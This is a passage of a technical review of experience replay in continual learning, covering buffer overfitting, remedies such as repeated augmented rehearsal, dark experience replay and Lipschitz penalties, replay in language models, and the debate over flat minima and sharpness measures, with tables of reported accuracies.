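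To find out why such heavy repetition did so little harm, Chaudhry and colleagues ran a smaller experiment with two tasks, recognising ordinary handwritten digits and then recognising digits rotated by a fixed angle. The buffer held ten examples from the first task, one of each digit. After training on the first task, the network classified 85 percent of that task's test digits correctly.

When training continued on the ten stored digits alone, accuracy on the first task fell to 40 percent. The network had started with a good solution and lost it by severely overfitting the ten examples. When training continued on both the stored digits and the rotated ones, the network still memorised the stored digits, with a loss close to zero. But its accuracy on the first task was higher than with the rotated digits alone, at every rotation angle.

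Chaudhry and colleagues concluded that the new data act as a regulariser, which discourages solutions that fit the training examples but generalise badly. With only ten stored digits, the network can rely on accidental details, such as one stray pixel in the stored 7. Thousands of slightly rotated digits make this much harder, because the same weights must also recognise their strokes and loops. The strength of the effect depends on the number of new examples, and whether it helps depends on how similar the tasks are. When the tasks were nearly adversarial, as when an upside-down 2 looks like a 5, joint training ended at 30 percent accuracy on the first task, compared with 40 percent from training on the buffer alone.

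They also measured accuracy on the first task after different amounts of training on the second.

| Rotation | New digits seen | ER: stored digits | ER: test digits | A-GEM: stored digits | A-GEM: test digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 1,000 | 100 | 86.2 | 86.6 | 82.5 |
| 10° | 20,000 | 100 | 91.6 | 100 | 91.5 |
| 90° | 1,000 | 100 | 69.4 | 73.3 | 52.1 |
| 90° | 20,000 | 100 | 33.4 | 100 | 33.0 |

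With ER, the network classified all ten stored digits correctly in every case, but its accuracy on test digits ranged from 33 to 92 percent. Perfect accuracy on the buffer is therefore a very poor guide to accuracy on the old task. The number of repetitions doesn't explain the range either. Each step used ten new and ten stored digits, so the network saw every stored digit about 100 times in the shorter runs and 2,000 times in the longer ones. The longer runs had higher test accuracy than the shorter ones at 10 degrees and much lower test accuracy at 90 degrees.

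Accuracy on the first task's whole training set stayed within 1.5 points of test accuracy. The network classified digits it had trained on but not stored in the buffer no more accurately than test digits, so almost all of the accuracy gap between stored and test digits arose during the second task.

After training on 1,000 new digits, A-GEM had memorised less of the buffer than ER and was also less accurate on the test digits. Chaudhry and colleagues describe this as underfitting. The result counts against the idea that less memorisation means better accuracy, although A-GEM also differs from ER in how it updates the weights.

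### Where replay comes to rest

Verwimp and colleagues returned to the question in 2021 in the harder class-incremental setting. They used five two-class tasks from MNIST, five from CIFAR-10 and five five-class tasks from miniImageNet, storing 50 examples per task for MNIST and 100 for the other two. They trained for one pass over the data on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and ten on miniImageNet. Replay raised average accuracy over plain fine-tuning by 60 points on MNIST, 9 on CIFAR-10 and 7 on miniImageNet. They accepted that replay works and asked where in the loss landscape it leaves the network.

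Let $w_1$ be the weights after the first task and $w_2$ the weights after the second task with replay. Verwimp and colleagues measured the loss along the straight line between them,

$$w(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,w_1 + \alpha\, w_2, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

Averaged over 100 runs, the first task's test loss rose steadily along the line from $w_1$ to $w_2$. The same was true of the line from $w_1$ to the weights after five tasks. The researchers also trained pairs of networks with different random buffers and found no rise in loss between the two solutions. They concluded that replay stays in the low-loss region it reached on the first task.

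The path alone doesn't show that $w_2$ is still a good solution for the first task. The lack of a hump rules out a ridge that the network would have had to cross to reach another valley, but the loss would also rise steadily along a straight path from the valley floor up its side.

They next plotted the loss on the plane through $w_1$, $w_2$ and the weights reached by fine-tuning without replay. Training first took large steps towards the fine-tuned solution, then turned and took small steps along a contour line of the loss on the old task's buffer. The network has already fitted the stored examples, so their gradient is small at first. As the weights move, the loss on these examples rises and their gradient grows until it balances the gradient from the new examples, by which point the weights are near the edge of the old task's low-loss region.

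The loss surface computed from the stored examples put that edge in the wrong place. On that surface, $w_2$ lay in a low area beside a steep ridge, but on the surface computed from test data it lay on the ridge itself. On miniImageNet, the loss on the first task's full training set also rose towards $w_2$ while the buffer loss stayed near zero, so replay itself had added overfitting.

Each map shows one run and only two of the many directions in the network's weight space, so Verwimp and colleagues also measured the length of the gradient over 100 random seeds. The gradient stayed small on the first task's buffer, but on the test set it grew after the second task and again by the fifth. This confirms that the two landscapes diverge, but forgetting can produce large test gradients even without overfitting.

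The network did not always memorise the buffer quickly. On CIFAR-10, it had seen each of the first task's stored images about 100 times by the end of the second task, but had not clearly overfitted them. By the end of the fifth task, it had seen each about 200 times and the buffer loss was near zero.

Verwimp and colleagues present their results as counter-evidence to the regulariser claim. In their account, a dissimilar new task pulls the network towards the misplaced ridge instead of regularising the old task. This agrees with the 90-degree rotation experiment, where more new data made things much worse. For similar tasks, the two accounts are compatible.

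### A few more steps on the buffer

If replay stops too close to the ridge, moving back towards the middle of the valley should help. Verwimp and colleagues tested this with ER-step, which finishes each task with up to 50 updates on the buffer alone. They trained for ten epochs per task to encourage overfitting. The table gives average accuracy in percent without and with the extra steps.

| Benchmark | 100 stored | 500 stored | 1,000 stored |
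|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 72.9 → 82.3 | 87.1 → 90.0 | 90.2 → 91.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.7 → 47.4 | 65.1 → 66.2 | 70.7 → 70.8 |
| miniImageNet | 25.7 → 29.8 | 39.7 → 42.3 | 46.6 → 47.4 |

The 9.4-point gain on MNIST is large. The gains on CIFAR-10 are within the variation between runs, and they may be slightly overstated because the table reports the best result from eight choices for the number of extra steps.

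It is odd that more training on the buffer should cure overfitting to it, since buffer-only training cut accuracy from 85 to 40 percent in the rotated-digit experiment. The amount of training may explain the difference, because none of the best settings for ER-step used more than 20 extra steps.

A simpler explanation is that ER-step corrects an imbalance between old and new classes. During the last MNIST task, half of every batch consists of the two newest digits, while all the others appear only in the half drawn from the buffer. The network therefore becomes biased towards predicting the newest digits. After the task, the buffer holds all ten digits in roughly equal numbers, so a few steps on it alone can correct this bias. Li and colleagues consider the imbalance a critical problem of simple replay.

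The small size of the updates also supports this explanation. For MNIST, ER-step made 20 updates with a learning rate of only 0.001. If the network had fitted every stored example almost perfectly, the gradients would have been tiny and the weights would hardly have moved. Either the network had not fully memorised the buffer, or a very small change in the weights altered many predictions. Neither possibility suggests that the extra steps undid deep memorisation.

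Later results show how much an imbalance between old and new classes can reduce accuracy. In *Forget Forgetting*, Cho, Moon and colleagues (2025) compared replay methods on CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks. With 20 stored images per class, plain replay reached 48.6 percent accuracy, while BiC and WA, which correct the bias towards new classes, reached 53.7 and 61.3 percent. Both methods also train the network to match its earlier outputs, so the correction may not account for the whole gain. With 400 images per class, there was little imbalance left to correct, and both did slightly worse than plain replay.

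Measuring accuracy on each task separately would help to show whether ER-step reduces overfitting or only rebalances the classes. If it only rebalances them, accuracy should rise on old tasks and fall on the newest one, and most of the gain should disappear when the network is given the task each image belongs to. If it reduces overfitting, accuracy on old tasks should improve even with that information. Verwimp and colleagues report only averages over all tasks in the class-incremental setting.

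### Would less memorisation help?

Verwimp and colleagues agree with Chaudhry and colleagues that networks usually memorise small buffers and that replay still beats fine-tuning by a wide margin. The strong reading of the 2017 warning raises a separate question, whether the network would do better with the same buffer if it did not memorise it. Neither paper tests this directly. A direct test would keep the stored examples and their influence fixed while making them harder to memorise. Altering the images each time they are repeated comes close, but it also adds variety.

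One indirect test is to retrain a network from scratch on the stored and current data, which removes the repetition of the oldest stored examples that a continually trained network accumulates over many tasks. If that repetition were the main problem, retraining should help most when the buffer is small. Cho and colleagues found the reverse on CIFAR-100.

| Stored images per class | Retrained from scratch | Continual replay |
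|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46.2 | 48.6 |
| 100 | 64.7 | 66.1 |
| 200 | 70.0 | 71.6 |
| 300 | 76.0 | 73.3 |
| 400 | 78.9 | 75.7 |

The continual network has an advantage because it also trained on images that the buffer later discarded. With small buffers, what it retained from those images seems to have outweighed any harm from extra repetition. The new network can also overfit the stored images, so the comparison concerns only the repetition that builds up over the sequence.

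Gong and colleagues looked for measurements that correlate with forgetting. They trained networks with a buffer of 2,000 images for 20 epochs per task, and recorded how much accuracy each old task lost whenever the network learned a new one. Agreement between the gradients of old and new examples had the strongest correlation, with more agreement accompanying less forgetting. After controlling for the old task's age and the new task's position in the sequence, the correlation under ER was −0.95 on CIFAR-100 and −0.80 on Tiny ImageNet.

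They also estimated how far the internal features of stored examples had drifted from those of the old task as a whole, and multiplied this by the sensitivity of the network's later layers. This product is closer to a measure of buffer overfitting, but its correlations with forgetting were only −0.37 and −0.30. Larger values went with less forgetting, the opposite of what we would expect if the drift caused forgetting, although they call the sign correct. Since they took all these measurements after the new task, the correlations can't establish a cause. They do suggest that conflict between tasks matters more than this form of overfitting.

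Memorisation can also be useful. In *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?*, Kozal, Wasilewski and colleagues (2025) used a definition of memorisation from ordinary training. An example's memorisation score is the probability that the network classifies it correctly when it is in the training set, minus the probability when it is left out. A typical picture of a cat scores near zero, because the network can learn to classify it from the other cats. A picture of an oddly lit cat that looks like a dog may score near one, because the network can get it right only by memorising it. The researchers estimated the scores for CIFAR-100 by training 250 networks on random halves of the data.

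With a buffer of 500 images, accuracy on examples with high memorisation scores fell sharply within two further tasks, but it stayed high when the network could revisit all old data. Kozal and colleagues conclude that the best accuracy requires some memorisation. They caution that scores from ordinary training may not identify what a network memorises when tasks come in sequence.

They then tested which examples are worth storing. Because exact scores take a lot of computation, they instead recorded the point in training after which the network always classified each example correctly, assuming that it learns general patterns early and memorises late. The next table gives average accuracy in percent with 500 stored images.

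| Examples stored | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random (reservoir) | 55.2 | 22.1 | 6.4 |
| Learned early | 56.0 | 25.9 | 7.9 |
| Learned late | 41.2 | 17.3 | 5.2 |

Storing the examples learned last lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 14 points. A small buffer has little room for images that do almost nothing to help the network classify others. The drop shrank as the buffer grew. With 20,000 stored images, reserving a tenth of the space for late-learned examples raised accuracy by 0.1 to 0.4 points, which is within the variation between runs. So the damage from memorising a small buffer may depend on whether the memorised examples are typical of their class.

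### What changes with a larger buffer

GEM's average accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 48.7 percent with 200 stored images to 65.4 percent with 5,120. This doesn't show that memorising the smaller buffer harmed accuracy, because more examples would help even a network that never memorised anything.

An early hint of overfitting came from reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by acting and receiving rewards. In *Experience Replay for Continual Learning*, Rolnick, Ahuja and colleagues (2018) trained an agent on three tasks in simulated 3D environments, cycling through them repeatedly. Half of the training data were new and half came from a buffer of earlier experience. Training lasted 900 million frames, and they compared buffers of 450 million, 50 million and 5 million frames. On the task with the largest differences, the average reward was 31.4, 30.8 and 30.3 respectively, compared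 with 18.0 without replay.

With the smallest buffer, the agent forgot slightly more between visits to a task. Rolnick and colleagues say this "may be" due to overfitting, since training returns to each stored frame more often. Once full, the smallest buffer repeats each frame about 90 times as often as the largest. But Rolnick and colleagues did not compare performance on stored and fresh experience, and the agent kept seeing new examples of each task because the tasks recurred. A buffer of five million frames is also very different from one that holds one image per class.

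The effect is much larger in image classifiers. Cho and colleagues varied the buffer size from the usual 20 images per class to most of the original data.

| Images stored per class on CIFAR-100 | Share of the training data | Accuracy of plain replay |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4% | 48.6 |
| 80 | 16% | 63.8 |
| 200 | 40% | 71.6 |
| 400 | 80% | 75.7 |

On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, accuracy rose from 50.5 percent with 20 stored images per class to 81.1 percent with 600, nearly half of the data. Plain replay also caught up with most of the specialised methods. Cho and colleagues argue that computing time is now far more expensive than storage, so practitioners often don't need tiny buffers. Keeping more data is the simplest defence against buffer overfitting where storage is cheap and privacy rules allow it.

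In their experiments, the network learned new tasks less well when the buffer was large. He and colleagues report something similar on Tiny ImageNet, where their measure of error on the newest task, after 20 tasks, rose from 1.01 without replay to 1.27 with half of the old data stored. Part of this rise is probably harmless, since a larger buffer also corrects the bias towards the newest classes. Cho and colleagues have stronger evidence that learning itself became harder. When they kept all the old data, the training loss fell more slowly in the continually trained network than in one whose weights they reset before each task. This can't be buffer overfitting in the usual sense, because the buffer held all the old data.

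### Replay in language models

Continued pretraining, which means training an existing language model on further text such as legal documents, can erase some of what the model knew. The original training corpus may be large enough for replay to draw on different old text each time, in which case the model has no small fixed set to memorise.

The model can also write its own replay data. In *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), a small transformer with 2 million weights learned addition, reversal, sorting and modular addition in turn, all on three-digit inputs. Without replay, it forgot earlier tasks. Adding examples that the model had generated itself eliminated the forgetting. These examples looked exactly like the original training data, which is much easier to achieve with three-digit sums than with everyday knowledge.

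When text does repeat, varied wording seems to matter more than the number of facts. Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*, trained small language models on invented biographies and then tested them on the same facts in new wording. With one biography per person, a model with 160 million weights got the first part of the answer right 96 percent of the time on its training text but 15 percent of the time in new wording. With five differently worded biographies per person, both figures were 95 percent. This was ordinary pretraining without replay, but it suggests that a model replaying only one wording per fact could remember the sentence without retaining the fact. In their experiments on continued pretraining, even a small share of replayed data substantially reduced forgetting.

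For large models, a more pressing problem may be that the replay data leave out some of the model's abilities. *Replay on Demand* (2026) describes a method that adds replay when the model's loss on old text rises above that of the original pretrained model:

$$\rho(x) = \ell(w_{\text{now}}; x) - \ell(w_{\text{pretrained}}; x)$$

The method substantially reduced the drop in accuracy on four tested capabilities compared with no replay. But it can respond only to forgetting that raises the loss on the available replay text. If that text contains no arithmetic, the model could forget arithmetic without triggering any replay, even if it has memorised none of the text.

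## Trials of remedies that act on the stored data or the inputs

If memorising the buffer lowers accuracy, making the buffer harder to memorise should raise it. This tests the strong reading of the overfitting claim, but few remedies change only how much the network memorises. ER-step, for example, raised accuracy by training more on the buffer, probably because the extra training rebalanced the old and new classes. Other researchers have altered the stored images, stored more information about each one, or penalised sharp changes in the network's outputs near those images.

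### Repeated augmented rehearsal

Making several updates on each incoming batch counters the undertraining caused by a single pass, but it also repeats the stored examples more often. Repeated augmented rehearsal (RAR), which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2022, combines the extra updates with data augmentation, meaning random changes to an image that leave its label correct. For each incoming batch of ten images, RAR performs the following steps ten times.

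1. Draw ten images at random from the buffer.
2. Apply a random transform to every image in both batches. A tool called RandAugment picks it from a list of 14, which includes rotations, shifts and changes of contrast.
3. Add the average gradients of the two batches and move the weights once.

To see what repetition does without the transforms, Zhang and colleagues trained a network on two miniImageNet tasks and stored 100 images from the first. With ten updates per batch, the final loss on the first task was 7.9 on test images and 2.1 on stored ones. The gap is very large, but the network had not memorised the buffer in the strict sense, since a loss of 2.1 is equivalent to giving every right answer a probability of about 12 percent. With the transforms, the loss surfaces for stored and test images looked much alike, and the final weights lay away from the high-loss ridge on both.

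The table gives average accuracy in percent on the full miniImageNet sequence of ten tasks, with 2,000 stored images.

| Training | No transforms | Random transforms |
|---|---|---|
| Single pass, ten updates per batch | 17.8 | 30.4 |
| 50 epochs per task | 20.4 | 32.6 |

Plain ER, with one update per batch and no transforms, reached 20.0 percent, so fifty epochs without transforms were hardly better than a single pass. With transforms, the extra training helped. RAR beat plain ER by 9 to 17 percentage points across four benchmarks and two buffer sizes, but took more than eight times as long to run on miniImageNet.

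Neither repeated updates nor transforms were reliable alone. Without transforms, accuracy on CIFAR-100 and miniImageNet fell quickly beyond two updates per batch. With only one update per batch, transforms lowered accuracy on three of the four datasets, all except CORe50, an object-recognition dataset with long tasks. When Zhang and colleagues combined the two, accuracy levelled off at around ten updates and showed no clear drop even at twenty.

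They explain this as a dilemma in which the network underfits the stream as a whole while overfitting the small part of it in the buffer. Extra updates reduce the underfitting but increase the overfitting, and transforms do the opposite. The fairest test of memorisation is therefore to compare RAR with training that repeats just as often but without transforms, and the two differ by 12.6 points on miniImageNet.

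### How much of the gain comes from the buffer

Part of that difference comes from the new images. Ten updates without transforms repeat the same ten new images ten times, and the network can overfit those as well as the stored ones. Zhang and colleagues tried transforming only one of the two batches. On miniImageNet, accuracy was 27.4 percent with transforms on the buffer batch alone, 24.5 with transforms on the new batch alone and 30.0 with both. Transforming only the new images therefore gave more than half of the gain over repetition alone, even though it left the stored images as easy to memorise as before. Zhang and colleagues suggest that varied new images regularise the network and so indirectly reduce overfitting to the buffer. The varied images may also help the network learn the new task.

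RAR's lead over plain ER grew with buffer size. On miniImageNet, it rose from 10.0 points with 2,000 stored images to 13.5 with 5,000, and on the full ImageNet dataset, it rose from 13 points with 20,000 stored images to 26 with 100,000. This also doesn't fit a simple overfitting explanation, because a larger buffer is harder to memorise and we would therefore expect RAR to help less. A likely reason for the growing lead is that plain ER makes too few updates to benefit much from a larger buffer.

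Augmentation also helps networks trained on plenty of data, and RandAugment is a general tool for image training. Random rotation adds the information that a tilted cat is still a cat, which the stored image alone does not provide. Isolating the part of the gain that comes from preventing buffer overfitting would require measuring how much the same transforms help a network trained on all the tasks together, which Zhang and colleagues do not report.

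After 50 epochs per task, transforms added 14.3 points on CORe50, 12.2 on miniImageNet, 11.3 on CIFAR-100 and 2.2 on CLRS. The datasets rank in the same order by the ratio of task size to buffer size, which the researchers had predicted would determine the risk of overfitting. But the ratio is almost the same for CIFAR-100 and CLRS, so it can't explain the large difference between their gains.

An adaptive version of RAR controls memorisation more directly by monitoring accuracy on the buffer batches and adjusting the number of updates and the strength of the transforms to keep it near a target, such as 90 percent. This raised average accuracy from 39.3 to 44.4 percent on CORe50 and from 28.6 to 35.0 percent on CLRS. As the sequence went on, the adaptive version generally used stronger transforms and fewer updates, as we would expect if the risk of overfitting grows. But it could also apply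 up to four transforms per image where standard RAR used one, so some of the gain may come from greater variety.

### Storing the network's earlier outputs

Another approach is to store more information about each example. Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning*, proposed dark experience replay (DER), which stores each image $x$ with the scores $z$ that the network gave its classes at the time. Later training keeps the network's current scores $h(x; w)$ close to the stored ones by minimising

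$$L_{\text{new}}(w) + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,z)}\,\|z - h(x; w)\|^2$$

where $L_{\text{new}}$ is the loss on the current task and the average runs over the buffer. A variant, DER++, also trains on the stored labels. The label of a cat picture records only that it shows a cat, while the scores also record how much it looked like a dog or a horse. A network can still memorise the scores, but it has to match several numbers per image.

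The table gives average accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10 split into five tasks. All the methods used random crops and flips, so augmentation doesn't explain the differences.

| Setting | Stored images | ER | DER | DER++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-incremental | 200 | 44.8 | 61.9 | 64.9 |
| Class-incremental | 5,120 | 82.5 | 83.8 | 85.2 |
| Task-incremental | 200 | 91.2 | 91.4 | 91.9 |

DER's 17-point gain with a small buffer nearly disappears with a large one, which is consistent with DER reducing overfitting. But the gain also nearly disappears with the same small buffer in the task-incremental setting, where the network only has to choose between classes within a task. This suggests that DER mostly improves comparisons between classes from different tasks. If it worked mainly by stopping the network from memorising the few cat images in the buffer, it should also help the network tell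 cats from the other class in the same task.

Stored scores are useful only if the network had learned something when it produced them. In single-pass training on CIFAR-100, Zhang and colleagues measured 8.4 percent accuracy for DER, which trains on stored scores, and 19.0 percent for ER. Adding RAR raised DER to 30.0 percent and ER to 27.8 percent.

Buzzega and colleagues also report that DER and DER++ reach flatter minima than ER. They added random noise to the final weights and measured the rise in loss over the training data of all tasks. They also computed the average squared length of the gradient over the same data, a common substitute for the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues. This second measure is weak evidence that flatness prevents forgetting, because forgetting also lengthens the gradients.

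### Penalising sensitivity around stored images

Bonicelli, Boschini and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Lipschitz-Driven Rehearsal in Continual Learning*, studied how replay changes the network's decisions near individual images. They mapped how far they could alter the pixels of each image from the first CIFAR-10 task before the network gave a wrong answer. As training moved on to later tasks, the region of correct answers tightened around the stored images and eroded around images from the same task that were not in the buffer.

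Their remedy, LiDER, limits how strongly the network reacts to changes in its input. The Lipschitz constant of a network $f$ is the smallest number $L$ for which

$$\|f(x) - f(x')\| \le L\,\|x - x'\|$$

holds for every pair of inputs. If $L = 5$, changing an input by 0.1 moves the output by at most 0.5. Computing $L$ exactly is impractical, but the product of the layers' own constants gives an upper bound. For a layer with weight matrix $W_k$, this constant is the spectral norm $\|W_k\|$, the most that the layer can stretch any vector. Three layers that each at most double a change can together multiply it by no more than eight.

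LiDER estimates each layer's stretch from the buffer images in the current batch. Let $F_k$ be the matrix of their normalised features after layer $k$, with one row per image, and let $M_k = F_k^\top F_{k-1}$. The largest eigenvalue $s_k$ of $M_k^\top M_k$ serves as an estimate of $\|W_k\|^2$. With $K$ layers, LiDER adds the following penalty to the usual replay loss:

$$\frac{\alpha}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} |s_k - c_k| \;+\; \frac{\beta}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} |s_k|$$

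The first term pulls each layer towards a target $c_k$, which the network learns along with its weights. Training could minimize this term just by moving the targets to where the layers already are, so the second term pulls every $s_k$ towards zero. On Split CIFAR-100 with 500 stored images, the penalty helped only when the targets were learned. DER++ reached 37.1 percent without the penalty, 36.4 percent with fixed targets and 39.3 percent with learned ones.

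Bonicelli and colleagues added LiDER to several replay methods, including DER++ and ER-ACE, a version of ER that uses separate losses for new and stored examples. The table gives average accuracy in percent without and with LiDER. The network for Split CUB was pretrained on ImageNet.

| Benchmark | Stored images | ER-ACE | DER++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split CIFAR-100 | 500 | 36.5 → 38.4 | 37.1 → 39.3 |
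| Split CIFAR-100 | 2,000 | 48.4 → 50.3 | 52.1 → 53.3 |
| Split miniImageNet | 2,000 | 22.6 → 24.1 | 23.4 → 28.3 |
| Split miniImageNet | 5,000 | 27.9 → 30.0 | 30.4 → 35.0 |
| Split CUB | 400 | 41.8 → 50.9 | 49.3 → 57.9 |
| Split CUB | 1,000 | 52.0 → 60.9 | 61.4 → 68.0 |

LiDER raised final accuracy in every case. The gain shrank somewhat for DER++ as the buffer grew, but hardly changed for ER-ACE. On miniImageNet with 2,000 stored images, LiDER raised ER-ACE's average forgetting from 23.7 to 26.0 points, so the higher final accuracy must have come from learning each task better initially.

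The best evidence that LiDER reduces memorisation comes from a test by Bonicelli and colleagues, who tried to identify which images from the first task were in a trained network's buffer. They slightly altered each image's pixels and measured how far the network's score for the correct class exceeded its scores for the other classes. Stored images stood out, especially when the buffer was small, but they were harder to identify after training with LiDER.

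It is less clear whether the accuracy gain depends on this effect. Applying the penalty to the current task's images instead of the stored ones still raised ER-ACE's accuracy from 41.8 to 48.4 percent on Split CUB with 400 stored images, nearly three-quarters of the full gain. On Split CIFAR-100 with 500 stored images, the same change lowered DER++'s accuracy from 37.1 to 34.8 percent. The penalty seems to work partly as general regularisation, to a degree that depends on the benchmark and the replay method.

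### Smoothness in the inputs and flatness in the weights

LiDER makes the network's outputs smooth with respect to its inputs, whereas the flat-minima hypothesis concerns changes to the weights. Consider a model with a single weight, $y = wx$. Changing the input by a small amount $\delta$ changes the output by $w\delta$, while changing the weight by $\Delta$ changes the output by $x\Delta$. The output is 1 both when $w = 10$ and $x = 0.1$ and when $w = 0.1$ and $x = 10$, but it is much more sensitive to the input than to the weight in the first case, and the reverse in the second.

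In *Input and Weight Space Smoothing for Semi-supervised Learning*, Cicek and Soatto (2018) trained three networks, with 1,000, 2,500 and 10,000 units per hidden layer, to separate two crescent-shaped groups of points. All three learned the same decision boundary and gave almost identical outputs, so they were equally robust to changes in the input. They then moved each network's weights step by step in the direction that raised the loss. The larger the network, the more steps it took before the loss visibly rose, so the larger networks were more robust to changes in the weights.

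Smoothness in the inputs and smoothness in the weights can still occur together. When Bonicelli and colleagues added LiDER to DER++ and ER-ACE, the networks became less sensitive to noise in their weights, and the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues fell. This is plausibly because a change to an early layer's weights reaches the output through the later layers, so limiting how much those layers stretch their input dampens the effect of that change as well as that of a change to the image. It is therefore hard to say which kind of smoothness, if either, produced the accuracy gain.

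Augmentation may have a similar double effect. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (Yoo and Yoon, 2025) relies on the fact that a change in the weights can often have the same effect as some change in the input. In the one-weight model, changing $w$ by $\Delta$ is equivalent to changing $x$ by $x\Delta/w$. A network with low loss on every slightly altered version of its training images should therefore also have low loss at nearby weights. The size of this guaranteed neighbourhood depends on the network, and it can be tiny if the outputs barely respond to some changes in the input.

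Their theorem compares the sharpest solution that fits the augmented data perfectly with the sharpest that fits the original data perfectly, so it does not guarantee that training will find a flatter solution. It also assumes that the transforms can produce every sufficiently small change to an image. Yoo and Yoon found that RandAugment produced relatively few images close to the originals on CIFAR-100, so the theory may not explain much of RAR's gain.

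### Similar gains from different methods

Eskandar, Imtiaz and colleagues (2025) compared several additions to replay in *STAR*. On Split CIFAR-100 with 500 stored images, ER-ACE reached 36.5 percent alone and 38.4 with LiDER. It reached 39.7 with DualHSIC, which encourages features that different tasks can share, and 40.2 with STAR, which keeps predictions on stored images stable under small weight changes. These gains are hard to interpret because another comparison in the same paper reports 38.0 percent for ER-ACE alone on the same benchmark and with the same buffer size. The two baseline figures differ by 1.5 points, which is nearly as large as the gain from LiDER.

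In that second comparison, plain ER reached 19.7 percent. Treating new and stored examples differently in the loss, as ER-ACE does, added about 18 points with the same number of stored images, far more than any of the later additions.

A penalty on the new images alone can also raise accuracy. Alssum, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Forget Less, Retain More*, use one that encourages the network to make a confident prediction for each new image while spreading its predictions overall evenly across all classes. This counters the tendency to assign everything to the newest classes. They report that adding the penalty to replay methods consistently improved results across datasets.

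## The flat-minima hypothesis and the evidence from training on one dataset

DER and LiDER both raised accuracy and left networks at flatter minima, but those trials could not show whether the flatness caused the gain. Researchers have studied the link between flatness and accuracy for decades on single datasets, where no task shift or replay buffer complicates it.

### Flatness as a short description

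*Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1994) proposed a training algorithm that looks for large regions of weight space with low error. In a test on stock market prediction, the algorithm did better than ordinary training, weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and a method for pruning networks.

Their argument for flatness rests on minimum description length, the idea that a model is more trustworthy if it takes fewer bits to write down. Suppose every weight lies between −8 and 8. If a weight can move by 0.1 either way with little effect on the error, we only need to record which of 80 intervals it falls in, which takes about 6.3 bits. If it can move by only 0.0001, there are 80,000 intervals, which takes about 16.3 bits. For a million weights, the difference is about 10 million bits.

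When a network with a short description fits its data, the fit is less likely to be luck, because few networks have short descriptions. At most $2^k$ networks have a description of exactly $k$ bits. The more candidates training can choose from, the better the best one will look by luck, as with the 100 classifiers that guessed at random. *Flat Minima* (1997), the later journal article, gives a Bayesian version of this argument and defines a flat minimum as a large connected region where the error stays roughly constant.

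The number of bits depends on the width of the interval relative to the range of the weight. If the weights and the intervals were both ten times larger, the description would have the same length. Many later measures of flatness use only the width, which turned out to be a serious weakness.

### Small and large batches

The hypothesis became popular again in 2016, when Keskar and colleagues used it to explain why networks trained with large batches often do worse on test data. Large batches are useful because they make it easier to divide the work of training among many processors.

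They trained six networks with batches of 256 examples and again with batches of a tenth of the training set, which is 5,000 images for CIFAR. Two were fully connected, one for handwritten digits (MNIST) and one for speech sounds (TIMIT). The other four were a shallow and a deep convolutional network for each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They trained each network with the Adam optimiser from five random starting points until the loss stopped improving.

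To measure sharpness, they searched a small box around the final weights for the highest training loss:

$$\phi(w) = 100 \times \frac{\max_{d \in C} \hat L(w+d) - \hat L(w)}{1 + \hat L(w)}, \qquad C = \{d : |d_i| \le \varepsilon(|w_i| + 1)\}$$

The next table gives test accuracy in percent and sharpness for $\varepsilon = 0.001$.

| Network | Accuracy, small batch | Accuracy, large batch | Sharpness, small batch | Sharpness, large batch |
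|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.0 | 97.8 | 1.2 | 205 |
| TIMIT | 64.0 | 59.5 | 1.4 | 311 |
| CIFAR-10, shallow | 80.0 | 77.3 | 28.6 | 707 |
| CIFAR-10, deep | 89.2 | 87.3 | 8.7 | 925 |
| CIFAR-100, shallow | 49.6 | 46.5 | 29.9 | 259 |
| CIFAR-100, deep | 63.1 | 57.8 | 12.8 | 422 |

If the loss starts near zero, a sharpness of 925 means that changing each weight by little more than a thousandth can raise the loss by about 9. Random guessing among ten classes gives a loss of 2.3. The search for the worst point was brief, so the true maximum could be higher.

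Both small-batch and large-batch training fitted the training data almost perfectly, and test accuracy did not peak and then decline as it does when training goes on too long. Keskar and colleagues suggest that noise explains the difference. A small batch gives a rough estimate of the gradient, and its random errors can push the weights out of a narrow valley but not out of a wide one. They tested this by switching from small batches to large ones partway through training. Switching early gave sharp, less accurate solutions, while switching after enough epochs gave flatter, more accurate ones, apparently because the weights had already reached a wide valley.

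### What the batch-size experiment leaves open

Batch size could affect sharpness and accuracy separately. One pass through CIFAR takes 195 updates with batches of 256 and 10 with batches of 5,000. The small-batch solutions ended 3 to 10 times further from their starting point. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) found that this distance grows with the logarithm of the number of updates. *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), a survey, describes experiments in which the accuracy gap came from too few updates and disappeared once the researchers adjusted the number of updates.

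Keskar and colleagues' attempts at a remedy also weaken the claim that sharp minima cause poor generalization, because some of the resulting large-batch networks were very sharp by this measure but no less accurate than the small-batch ones. When they added random rotations, shifts and reflections, the deep CIFAR-10 network reached 90.3 percent accuracy with large batches and 89.8 percent with small ones. Its sharpness with large batches was still 469, more than 50 times that of the original small-batch network. On CIFAR-100, the deep network reached 65.9 percent with large batches, with a sharpness of 271, and 63.1 percent with small ones.

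### Measures that can disagree

Four measures of sharpness are common, and they can rank the same two minima in opposite orders. For example, a network with 1,000 weights might have two minima, A and B. At A, one eigenvalue of the Hessian is 200 and the rest are zero. At B, all 1,000 eigenvalues are 2. A is sharper when measured by the largest eigenvalue (200 versus 2), but B is sharper when measured by the trace, which is the sum of the eigenvalues (2,000 versus 200).

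| Measure | Value near a minimum | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest eigenvalue | $\lambda_{\max}$ | 200 | 2 |
| Trace (sum of the eigenvalues) | $\mathrm{tr}\,H$ | 200 | 2,000 |
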